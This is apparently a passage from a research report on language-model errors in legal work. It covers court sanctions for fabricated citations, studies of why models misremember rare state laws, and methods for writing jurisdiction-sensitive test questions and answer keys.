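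Local counsel is the person most likely to recognize a wrong statement of local law, but can do little more than sign a brief that arrives an hour before the deadline. Courts still see local counsel as a remedy. Charlotin records that in January 2026 a federal judge in Indiana ordered a lawyer whose filing contained two invented cases to retain local counsel. A local lawyer who signs a late brief cannot count on leniency. More courts were "coming down on 'non-offending counsel'" for other lawyers' AI mistakes, according to a June ABA Journal headline reproduced in Currier (2026).

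*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware decision, *Leiske v. Kidd*, issued by the state's Court of Chancery on November 13. A lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff, so he did not lack guidance. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

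The size of a penalty often depends on how the lawyer behaved after being caught. An Oregon lawyer had to pay $15,500 in December 2025 partly because he had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic", as Bloomberg Government reports. The Fifth Circuit also faulted the lawyer it fined for not being forthcoming, while the judges in *Farris* gave the lawyer in that case some credit for candor. Someone testing an assistant therefore shouldn't use fines to rank its errors by how dangerous they are to clients.

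### No denominator

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because it undercounts the filings with errors and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". UNC Law Library's post calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Both could be right, since the 2,334 cases could come from a low error rate across a very large number of filings, or from a high error rate if courts rarely detect the errors.

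The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. The count rose through 2025 while more lawyers were starting to use AI, so it could have risen even if the tools were improving. The recent decline is more informative. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing that fast and courts are checking as carefully as before, fewer cases would mean that invented citations have become rarer per filing, though they are only one kind of error.

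Even the number of published decisions is uncertain. In the first week of June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library. About 720 of Charlotin's cases were federal and 340 were state, although state courts hear far more cases than federal ones. Federal rulings are easier to search for, so the database is probably least complete for state courts, where judges apply their own state's rules every day.

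### Why invented cases dominate

One search exposes an invented case, but it doesn't expose a brief that presents the majority rule as the law of a state that follows the minority rule. To catch that error, a reader has to know, or decide to look up, what that state's courts have held. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the general point that a real citation supports a claim only if the authority is good for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court.

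Opposing lawyers often miss even invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over briefs "replete" with fabricated quotations and citations. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* explains that the court awarded nothing to the other side, partly because that side's lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court did. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the court also found the nonexistent cases itself, then asked the opposing lawyer why he or she hadn't. Opponents now have a financial reason to look, because an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. That incentive will mostly bring more fake citations to light, since they are the easiest errors to prove.

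A late-January 2026 version of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23 and the faults in each filing. Some filings had several faults.

| Fault in the filing | Decisions | Decisions where it was the only fault listed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or other material | 47 | 26 |
| False quotation | 10 | 2 |
| Misdescribed authority or document | 17 | 0 |
| Case law that a court had overturned | 2 | 0 |

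All 50 filings contained an invented item or a false quotation, which a text search can expose. Misdescriptions of real law were fairly common but never appeared alone. The most likely explanation is that finding a fake prompts someone to read the rest of the brief. Similarly, in *Farris*, the odd file name and false quotations led the judges to the misstated holdings. A brief that misdescribes real law but contains no fakes gives a busy judge much less reason to start checking.

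Fakes also tend to be the evidence that AI was involved. In 44 of the 50 decisions, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied". A judge who finds a nonexistent case can reasonably infer that a chatbot produced it, because people rarely invent cases. Stating the wrong state's rule doesn't point to AI in the same way, because lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots existed. Even a judge who catches it may have no reason to mention AI, and the decision would then not qualify for the database.

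Uneven detection could greatly distort the public record. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite an invented case and another 1,000 that give the wrong state's rule. If courts catch half of the first group and one in fifty of the second, the record will contain 500 invented-case errors and 20 wrong-state errors. Someone who treated the record as a representative sample would conclude that invented cases were 25 times as common, when the two errors were equally common. These detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

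Software can catch some errors that courts miss, but it may not catch them all. Charlotin's checking program found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in a Kansas brief where the court had not established whether there were any. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether fourteen configurations of AI models could find errors introduced into real legal citations. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that named the wrong case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Telling the models to verify the cited page helped but also produced more false alarms. A model that accepts a citation because the topic looks right would probably also accept an Oregon case on a question of California law.

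### Wrong states, missed deadlines and court rules

A brief search found no decision in which a court squarely blames AI for giving a lawyer the wrong state's law, a wrong deadline or the wrong court rule. The database's labels for the 50 decisions above don't include one for wrong-jurisdiction errors, so any such errors would probably be listed under "misrepresented". The search did find a few decisions that come close.

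Human Resources Director's *Court fines lawyer $15,000 over AI citations in Starbucks bias case* (2026) reports that a discrimination charge against Starbucks failed because of a missed deadline, and that the court separately fined the lawyer over AI citations. The article doesn't suggest that AI miscalculated the deadline. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a California lawyer lost the right to represent the policyholders in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge complained of "inaccurate and fictitious" cases and holdings, though a chatbot could also easily have given the lawyer another state's rule, since insurance is mostly a matter of state law. In a decision published by New York Courts, a lawyer had written to the judge without permission to file a further reply, but the accusation that she misused AI concerned her citations.

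One of the oldest entries in Charlotin's list is the closest match to a missed court rule. In April 2023 a Brazilian lawyer asked to join an election case as an outside adviser to the court, and attached a fable he had written with ChatGPT. Brazil's top electoral court fined him, partly because its rules don't allow such advisers in electoral proceedings. Nothing in the entry indicates that ChatGPT had told him they were allowed. A month later, a man representing himself in Western Australia argued that the court could transfer his criminal case to another state. The court had no such power, and the authorities he cited for it were fictitious. The court suspected that he had used AI to help prepare his later submissions. If he had cited real cases from a country that allows such transfers, the court would have had to explain why they did not apply in Australia.

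Judges catch misstatements of local law when they know the subject. In an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a panel of Florida appellate judges rebuked a lawyer whose "computer generated searches" had misstated the law, and mentioned that they had been members of the Florida Bar for a combined century. *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that West Virginia's highest court confronted a lawyer in October 2026 over "fabricated" syllabus points. Syllabus points are the numbered statements of law that the court puts at the head of its own opinions, so its justices are especially well placed to recognize a false one.

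Such decisions would be scarce whether AI tools got local rules wrong rarely or often. A judge who spots another state's rule in a brief can apply the right rule and decide against the side that cited the wrong one, without a hearing on how the mistake arose. Most legal advice never reaches a judge. In the earlier example, the lawyer told the California studio owner that she owed no state unemployment tax. That advice involved no filing, and no opponent was looking for errors. The mistake would come to light when the state's tax department sent a bill, and there would be no court decision for Charlotin to add to his list.

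## Why models remember some states' law better than others

Researchers can measure how often language models get local rules wrong by asking them questions with known answers, which is necessary because court decisions can't show the error rate. In these tests, the models answered questions about some states' law more accurately than others', probably in part because some states appear far more often in the training text. California has about 39 million people and Wyoming fewer than 600,000, so lawyers, agencies and newspapers write much more about California's rules. Many local rules are what researchers call *long-tail knowledge*, facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

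### Accuracy and repetition

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how much repetition in the training data affects what models remember. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer (for example, Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born), then compared the counts with the models' answers. The largest BLOOM model got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

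The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer it. Ten "relevant" documents might therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. For a more direct test, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents made the model much worse on questions that originally had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had only a few, which both versions answered badly. A model like this one would have learned little about a state rule that appeared on only a handful of web pages.

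Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion parameters to match people, more than five million times its actual size. That is a poor forecast for today's models, which have improved in ways other than size. A more lasting finding is that largely the same facts were common or rare across five text collections, even though these were gathered separately. So another large sample of the web would probably add much more about California than about Wyoming. Giving the model a relevant passage worked better, and helped most with rare facts.

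### A lower bound on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts. The result extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The result depends on the *singleton rate*, which is the number of singletons divided by the total number of statements, including repeats. A singleton is a fact that the training text states exactly once. Suppose a country charges hundreds of thousands of filing fees. Each is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000, and the amounts follow no pattern. The training text contains one million statements of these fees.

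| Fees | Times the text states each fee | Total statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fees in the largest state | 500 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 fees in middle-sized states | 3 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 fees in small states | 1 | 200,000 |

The singleton rate is 200,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 20%, even though singletons make up two-thirds of the fees in the text.

Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If one statement in five is about a fee that appears nowhere else in the training text, then about one in five new statements will be about a fee the text never mentioned. A model asked about such a fee has one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly. A base model will usually guess anyway, because it has learned to imitate text that usually gives an amount instead of "I don't know".

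Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (999 in the example). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/E with how often those answers appear in real text. Ordinary training pushes δ toward zero.

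With δ at zero, the example gives 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.118, so the model must be wrong at least 8% of the time. If the text were a hundred times larger with the same proportions, the minimum error rate would rise to about 18%, because the third term shrinks as N grows. Both figures are averages that weight each question by how often the training text mentions it. A lawyer who asks only about fees in small states should expect a much higher error rate.

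State law only partly fits the formula's assumption that facts follow no pattern, since states often share a rule, such as the federal employer test. The bound also guarantees nothing for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one wrong answer, which makes the second term 2 and the total negative. Nor does it guarantee anything for small collections of facts, since with 10,000 statements the third term alone is 0.90.

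The bound also doesn't apply to finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never make this kind of error if it answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know." Developers can train a model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests discourage this by rewarding guesses. The theorem helps explain why models make errors about rare rules, but it can't predict how often a particular assistant will get Wyoming's rules wrong.

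### Prominent and obscure courts

Early evidence from law pointed the same way. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues sent more than 800,000 queries about federal court cases to four models, all now long out of date. On questions they could check against records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

Overall, the models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases, more about appeals court cases and the most about trial court cases. When asked which court had decided a case, GPT-4 was always right for Supreme Court cases but wrong for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of trial court cases. Not every task followed this pattern. When given a few worked examples and asked for a case's citation, GPT-4 was wrong for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of trial court cases.

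Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential circuit, so a court's prominence can't fully explain the differences. On Supreme Court cases, the models made far fewer errors for roughly the most prominent tenth, measured by how other cases cite them.

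Dahl and colleagues warned of a legal "monoculture", in which people everywhere get answers based on a few prominent sources. Clients in small states would then tend to be told the law of larger ones. But the study covered only federal courts, so its evidence about state law is indirect.

### LaborBench

To test state law directly, Hariri and Ho built a benchmark called LaborBench from the U.S. Department of Labor's 2023 comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen lawyers at the department spend roughly six months preparing each comparison. Hariri and Ho converted its 86 tables into 3,700 questions with known answers and wrote 1,272 yes-or-no questions. A typical question is whether a state lets people have state income tax withheld from their unemployment benefits.

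Hariri and Ho used only yes-or-no questions. Three models answered from recall, and five answered with retrieval. To make the search easier, Hariri and Ho limited the collection to each state's unemployment insurance laws. All five models date from 2024, and three were small, inexpensive versions.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and the recall score. *Precision* is the share of a model's yes answers that are correct. The *recall score* is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes that the model got right. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly. With retrieval, the models had a precision of 0.57 and a recall score of 0.81, for an F1 of 0.67.

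| Model | F1 from recall | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not tested | 0.65 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The overall rise from 0.48 to 0.67 exaggerates the typical benefit of retrieval. Gemini lowered the first figure by answering no to nearly everything, including 89% of the questions where the answer was yes. The other two models gained 0.11 to 0.13.

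From recall, the three models were right 51% to 56% of the time. Their scores imply that the correct answer was yes for about 42% of the questions, so someone who always answered no would have been right more often, about 58% of the time. Someone who always answered yes would have had an F1 of 0.59, higher than any of the three models. Retrieval raised overall accuracy to 66%, only about eight points better than always answering no.

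Results also varied widely between states. F1 ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi without retrieval, and from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas with it. Retrieval raised F1 by only 0.05 for California but by 0.30 for Idaho. It tended to help more for states with smaller populations (r = −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier). This would be expected if models had learned more of the large states' law in training, leaving less for retrieval to add.

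Population is a weak predictor, though. A correlation of −0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation between states, and Mississippi, which had the best score from memory, has fewer people than Louisiana, which had the worst. F1 also depends on the share of a state's correct answers that are yes. A model that always answered yes would score 0.46 in a state where that share was 30% and 0.67 in a state where it was half. Some of the spread between states may therefore come from differences in the share of yes answers.

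How a state organizes its law could also matter. *Place Matters* (2025) compared models' answers to legal questions about Los Angeles, London and elsewhere. On family law, the models often cited only the California Family Code for Los Angeles, but cited several laws for London. A rule in one well-known code may be easier to learn than one spread over several statutes, even if both places generate the same amount of text.

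The LaborBench scores are weak evidence of how well a current assistant would do, because the models tested are old. The questions are still useful, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) used them to test newer legal research tools.

### Interference from the majority rule

A model may get a state's rule wrong because it never learned the rule. It may also have learned the rule, or even have it in the prompt, and still answer as if the more common rule applied. This second kind of failure is called *interference*.

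Doyle and Tucker (2026), in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, tried to separate reasoning from memory. They tested models on three subjects: damages (the money a court awards), hearsay (statements made outside court that someone offers as evidence) and noncompete agreements (promises not to work for a competitor). For each subject they used a majority rule, a minority rule and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. They told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it one of the rules and a set of facts. Each subject had 8 to 12 sets of facts, written so that changing the rule changed the correct answer.

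Most states enforce a noncompete agreement if its length and geographic reach are reasonable, while California generally refuses to enforce one against an employee. A made-up rule might enforce noncompetes only against employees over 40. A 30-year-old designer who has signed a reasonable one-year agreement would be bound under the majority rule, but not under California's rule or the made-up one. A model that reads each rule and applies it should do about equally well on all three cases.

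Doyle and Tucker's models did best on majority rules and worst on minority rules, with the hypothetical rules in between. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this, since the hypothetical rules should have been the least familiar. Doyle and Tucker suggest that common rules interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them.

This doesn't fully explain why models did better on hypothetical rules, which can also contradict the majority rule. A model may have to work through an unfamiliar rule from its wording, whereas a minority rule may lead it to draw on legal writing in its training data that also discusses the majority rule. The hypothetical rules may also have been easier to apply. Each set of facts makes up 8% to 12.5% of the test for its subject, so a couple of awkward ones could affect the order. The result is a good reason to test minority rules separately, but it doesn't establish why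 models do worse on them.

Interference could arise when one of two similar statements appears more often in the training data. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their wording but had different endings. They made one statement in each pair appear 2 to 100 times as often as the other. The models sometimes gave the common ending when the prompt called for the rare one. This error rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 increased it about as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

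The error also became more likely when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. If the same thing happens with legal questions, the owner of the California pottery studio would be more likely to get the federal employer test when she describes her business at length and mentions California only once. A tester could check this by asking short and long versions of the same question.

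Zhang and colleagues also found more interference in larger models, among models of up to 13 billion parameters, while Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recall more rare facts. Both findings could be true, since a larger model might learn more rare facts overall but still confuse the ones that closely resemble a common fact. Both studies tested models that are now old, so neither settles how size affects today's models.

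If a model doesn't know Idaho's rule, a lawyer should be able to fix most of the problem by giving it the statute. If the majority rule is interfering with its answer, the statute may not be enough, since the models Doyle and Tucker tested had the correct rule in the prompt and still did worst on minority rules.

Errors from interference may also be harder to spot. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted a small Llama model's wrong answers by whether they drew on something the model associated with the subject. For the least popular subjects, errors without such an association made up 94% of all answers, and errors with one made up 1%. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. The model's internal activity was much the same for errors based on associations as for correct answers. A system that warns users when a model shows signs of uncertainty might therefore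 catch a guess about Wyoming law but miss the federal rule given in place of California's.

### What newer models remember

The best recent evidence on how well models recall state rules is Feng's *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026). Feng asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Each question named the state, the date and the specific limit, and asked for the answer as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked 153 questions twice each, covering three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models could not look anything up.

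| Income limit | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 59% correct | 57% correct |
| Infants under one | 48% correct | 68% correct |
| Parents | 21% correct | 28% correct |

These scores are much more impressive than they would be on a yes-or-no test. Each limit has at least 30 different values across the states, and no single value applies in as many as 12% of them, so a model that gave the same number everywhere would score below 12%. The models had clearly learned many states' individual figures. They were also at a disadvantage, because Feng turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum.

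Many of the errors were wrong-jurisdiction errors, in which the model gave another state's current limit. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong-state number both times on 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% as New Mexico's limit for infants.

Other errors came from out-of-date law. On the parent limits, Claude gave an old figure for the correct state on 12 of the 51 questions, and GPT did so on 13. In states that set this limit in dollars, the percentage changes every year, so a model can learn the correct figure and be wrong a year later.

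A wrong answer can match both another state's limit and an old limit for the correct state, so a careless tester could confuse the two kinds of error. Claude gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41%, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018. If Feng had counted every wrong answer that matched another state's limit, the totals would have been 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude instead of 25 and 10. The strictest check, which also excluded answers matching any other number listed for the correct state, reduced the totals to 15 and 8.

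Even the remaining matches don't prove interference, since with so many different values, a wrong guess will sometimes equal another state's limit by chance. Feng checked whether figures that a model gave correctly for one state tended to appear in its answers for others, and found no significant effect. That test could use only the 35 states with a unique value, so it might have missed a real effect. Medicaid limits are also poorly suited to detecting interference from a majority rule, because no single value dominates.

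Feng did not compare large states with small ones, so it is still unclear whether the gap Hariri and Ho found has closed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some reason to think that strong models have fewer weak areas. On 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, while the weakest model scored 57.7%. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least 85% in most areas of law. The models' average was 81% for labor law but 71% for procedural law, the area closest to court rules. These questions covered one country's law and offered answers to choose from, so they were easier than recalling a figure for each of fifty states.

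High scores on published tests can also overstate what a model knows. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that models can do better on tax law questions because test material was in their training data. LaborBench has the same weakness, since its questions are public and its answers come from a government publication. A newer model might score well on it without knowing any more about state rules that nobody has collected in a table.

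Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI products, found that legal AI products did well on every type of research question except surveys of all fifty states. These surveys are hard even for an accurate tool, because a small error rate adds up over fifty answers.

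## Writing test questions from local rules

Published questions may not cover the local rules that a law firm's clients ask about, so the firm will probably have to write some questions of its own. A good question has one answer that someone can prove from a legal text, and it exposes an assistant that gives the majority rule everywhere.

### From a rule to a question

The tester starts by choosing a legal question whose answer varies by state and depends on something definite, such as an amount or a number of days. Rules about what is "reasonable" make poor test questions, because two competent lawyers can disagree about them. The rule for which employers owe state unemployment tax works well.

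She then finds the majority rule and at least one minority rule. She can start with the U.S. Department of Labor list for January 2026, which shows low quarterly thresholds in California, Nevada ($225) and New York ($300). Next, she reads the statutes. Section 201.021 of the Texas *Labor Code* has the usual test of 20 weeks or $1,500. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Thresholds for Coverage Under Employment-Related Laws* calls the federal definitions "almost identical" to the Texas ones, so Texas can represent the majority and California the minority.

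The question now needs one set of facts that gives opposite results in the two states, and the pottery studio's facts already do. In this version, the helper works twelve Saturdays between July and September 2026 at $110 each. The $1,320 in wages makes the studio an employer in California but not in Texas. Neither result is close, so an assistant that gets one wrong has probably used the wrong rule rather than made an arithmetic error.

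The facts must also rule out exceptions. Public.Law's *Tex. Labor Code Section 201.027* defines as an employer anyone who pays $1,000 or more in cash wages in a quarter for domestic service in a private home. If the helper cleaned the owner's house instead of loading kilns, the Texas answer would change to yes. Charities have a separate threshold of four workers in 20 different weeks, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Labor Code Section 201.023*, and farm labor has its own section. The question should therefore describe an ordinary for-profit business with a helper who works in the studio as an employee. The helper should not be related to the owner, since unemployment taxes often exclude work for close family. The owner should be a sole proprietor, because an owner whose corporation pays her for her work may count as a second employee.

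The question also needs a date, here September 30, 2026. CalChamber's *Employers Subject to the Unemployment Insurance Tax* explains that California counts wages over the current or previous calendar year. Texas does the same, so a studio can start or stop counting as an employer even if the law stays the same. A past date is safer than a future one because the legislature can no longer easily change the answer.

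The tester then copies the controlling text into the answer key, with the section number, the source and the date she copied it. Section 675 has the same wording in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) and the 2026 copy in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* only because it hasn't changed. Justia warns that a newer version of the code exists, and a tester who kept copying from old editions would eventually copy a rule that had changed. Counsel Stack is a commercial publisher, so the tester should also compare its text with the state's official site.

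Last, a lawyer from each state checks the answer, looking for anything the section alone doesn't show, such as a regulation, a court decision or a recent amendment. She should answer the question before she sees the proposed key, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. The studio question still needs this check from a Texas lawyer and a California lawyer before anyone uses it.

The key should require the rule and its source as well as a "yes" or "no", because an assistant could reach the right answer for California by applying Nevada's $225 threshold or by guessing. Kuzma argues in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* that marking only the conclusion ignores what makes a legal answer acceptable, including its sources, their authority and whether they are still in force. For the studio, the key should require a "yes", the $100 threshold and section 675.

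### Five versions of the studio question

The same facts can test several abilities if the tester changes only the information about the law that applies.

| Version | What the prompt adds | Correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Majority state | The studio is in Texas | Answer no, and give both parts of the test in section 201.021 |
| Minority state | The studio is in California | Answer yes, and give the $100 threshold and section 675 |
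| Invented rule | The studio is in a fictional state, where a business is an employer if anyone worked for it on ten or more Saturdays in the calendar year | Answer yes, because the helper worked twelve |
| No state named | Nothing about location | Ask for the state, or explain that the answer depends on it |
| Text withheld | The studio is in California. The assistant may use only the attached documents, which include the federal and Texas statutes but not section 675 | Point out that California's definition is missing, and decline to answer for California |

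An assistant that always answers no would get the Texas version right and the California version wrong, and score 50%. A better method is to score the two as a pair and give credit only if both answers are correct. Always answering no then scores 0%, and guessing at random scores 25% on average.

The invented rule tests whether the assistant applies the text in front of it, because no model can have learned the rule in training. Doyle and Tucker used hypothetical rules for the same purpose. A second invented rule, with a threshold of fifteen Saturdays, makes the correct answer no. An assistant that gives the majority answer regardless of the text will fail the ten-Saturday rule, and one that tends to answer yes will fail the fifteen-Saturday rule. The prompt should say that the state is fictional, so that the assistant doesn't lose marks for objecting that no such state exists.

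When the prompt names no state, a flat "no" is wrong even though it would be right in most of the country. The assistant may add that the owner owes no federal unemployment tax, which is true wherever she is.

In the withheld-text version, the tester has to turn off web search, or the assistant will find section 675. The assistant might also know the $100 threshold from training and give it anyway. That answer would state the law correctly but break the instruction to use only the documents, so the tester should record it separately from an answer that applies the Texas or federal test to California. If the assistant fails the ordinary California version, the tester can ask again with section 675 in the prompt to see whether it didn't know the rule or can't apply it.

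### Ready-made questions

A tester can save work by borrowing questions, as long as she knows what they measure. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built 9,765 questions about bankruptcy in *OpenExempt*. Rules called exemptions let people who file for bankruptcy keep some property, such as a car up to a certain value, from creditors. Each state has its own exemptions, and some also let people choose the federal ones. The questions cover federal law and five states (Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin).

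The exemptions someone can claim when she files for bankruptcy depend on where she lived beforehand. If she lived in one state for the 730 days before filing, that state's law applies. Otherwise, the law that applies is that of the state where she lived for most of the 180 days before that period. In one question, a man moves from Pennsylvania to Arizona in February 2024 and files that July. The correct answer is that he may use Pennsylvania's exemptions or the federal ones, but not Arizona's.

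A program writes the facts from templates and calculates the answers from coded versions of the statutes. The prompt includes the statutes, so the questions test whether a model can pick the right state and apply its law, but not whether it can recall that law. Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025. When the person had lived in only one place, GPT-5 identified the available exemption laws perfectly. Its F1 score fell to 0.85 with three past homes and 0.69 with four.

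Choosing the law also caused most of GPT-5's errors at a later step, matching property to exemptions. For people with four past homes, it scored 0.71 on this step, but 0.98 when the prompt listed the jurisdictions whose exemptions were available. Irrelevant details, such as a short work trip to another state, did little harm to the best models on simple tasks. But on the task of finding the best overall set of exemptions, such details lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 from 0.88 to 0.15. Newer models may do better, which a tester can check by generating new cases with the same program.

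Housing law gives test writers more states to choose from. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) adapted a database of eviction laws from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. Legally trained researchers and students had built the database by looking up each jurisdiction's law. The adapted set has 6,853 yes-or-no questions linked to supporting statutes and another 9,297 with no linked statutes. A typical question is whether a landlord can evict a tenant for failing to dispose of waste.

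These questions can test recall, retrieval or the reading of a statute, depending on what the tester supplies. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered 71.7% correctly when given passages from a search. That was 23.5 points higher than without them, which implies about 48% from recall, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The statutes mostly date from 2021, so a tester has to update the answer keys before using the questions to judge advice given today.

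The best example to follow for questions about dates is *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026). It turned decisions of three Thai courts into 1,670 cases across 17 areas of law, each with the statutes in force on the day of the decision and their current text. In one case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister died. The court refused in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that relies on today's text gives the wrong answer for 2014.

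Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) the right sections in either the current or the earlier version. Other models marked the answers out of 10, using the Thai bar examiners' scale. Reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points on cases where an amendment had changed the relevant rule and by 0.79 where the law had since been repealed. It made no difference where an amendment had changed only the wording. The models mostly still cited the right sections after a rule change, so checking only section numbers would have missed most of the drop in quality.

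Stronger models score much higher on this law. On a set of 500 unpublished cases, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force, the best result among 33 models. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with search. People reviewed every case, but Claude models selected and extracted them and one of the three markers was a Claude model, so narrow leads at the top may not mean much. The cases concern one country's national law, so they can't test whether an assistant confuses one state's law with another's. An American tester can still borrow the method of storing the old and new text side by side.

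### How answer keys go wrong

Some wrong answer keys come from expired provisions that remain in the code. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* describes a question about how states calculate weekly unemployment benefits. Michigan's code still contains a formula based on 67% of a worker's after-tax weekly wage, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. Indiana's code has a method for claims filed before July 2012. An assistant that reports either formula accurately describes the code, and the question didn't specify whether expired provisions counted. Adding "for a claim filed on September 30, 2026" would make clear that they don't.

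Other answer keys are wrong because the rule isn't in a statute. Some states let people who receive unemployment benefits look only for part-time work, but in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that permission is in regulations or policy documents. Someone who built a key from the statutes alone would record "no" for all three. Even with a correct key, an assistant that can search only statutes will fail a question whose answer is in a regulation, however well it reads them. The key should therefore record what kind of document the rule comes from.

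Experts also miss things, as the Labor Department's lawyers did in the tables behind LaborBench, and converting a table into questions can turn an omission into a wrong answer. Hariri and Ho used the table of states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one to make a yes-or-no question for every state, and recorded "no" for those not on the list. If the lawyers had overlooked a state, the answer key would mark a correct "yes" as an error. The housing questions carry a similar risk because Zheng and colleagues turned each option of a multiple-choice question into its own yes-or-no question, so an option that a researcher forgot to select would become a "no".

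The word "differs" is also ambiguous, because a state can copy the federal thresholds exactly but treat farm workers or charities differently. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* recommends specifying whether any difference counts or only a change to the core requirements. It is simpler to ask what the state's threshold is.

A tester should have a lawyer review any answer that contradicts the key but cites a real provision, along with a random sample of the answers marked correct. Without that sample, the review can only raise the assistant's score, because nobody will find the questions that the assistant and the key both got wrong.

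### How many questions

If an assistant gets a share *p* of questions wrong, its chance of answering *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% confidence upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score. This limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Questions | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | After one error |
|---|---|---|
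| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

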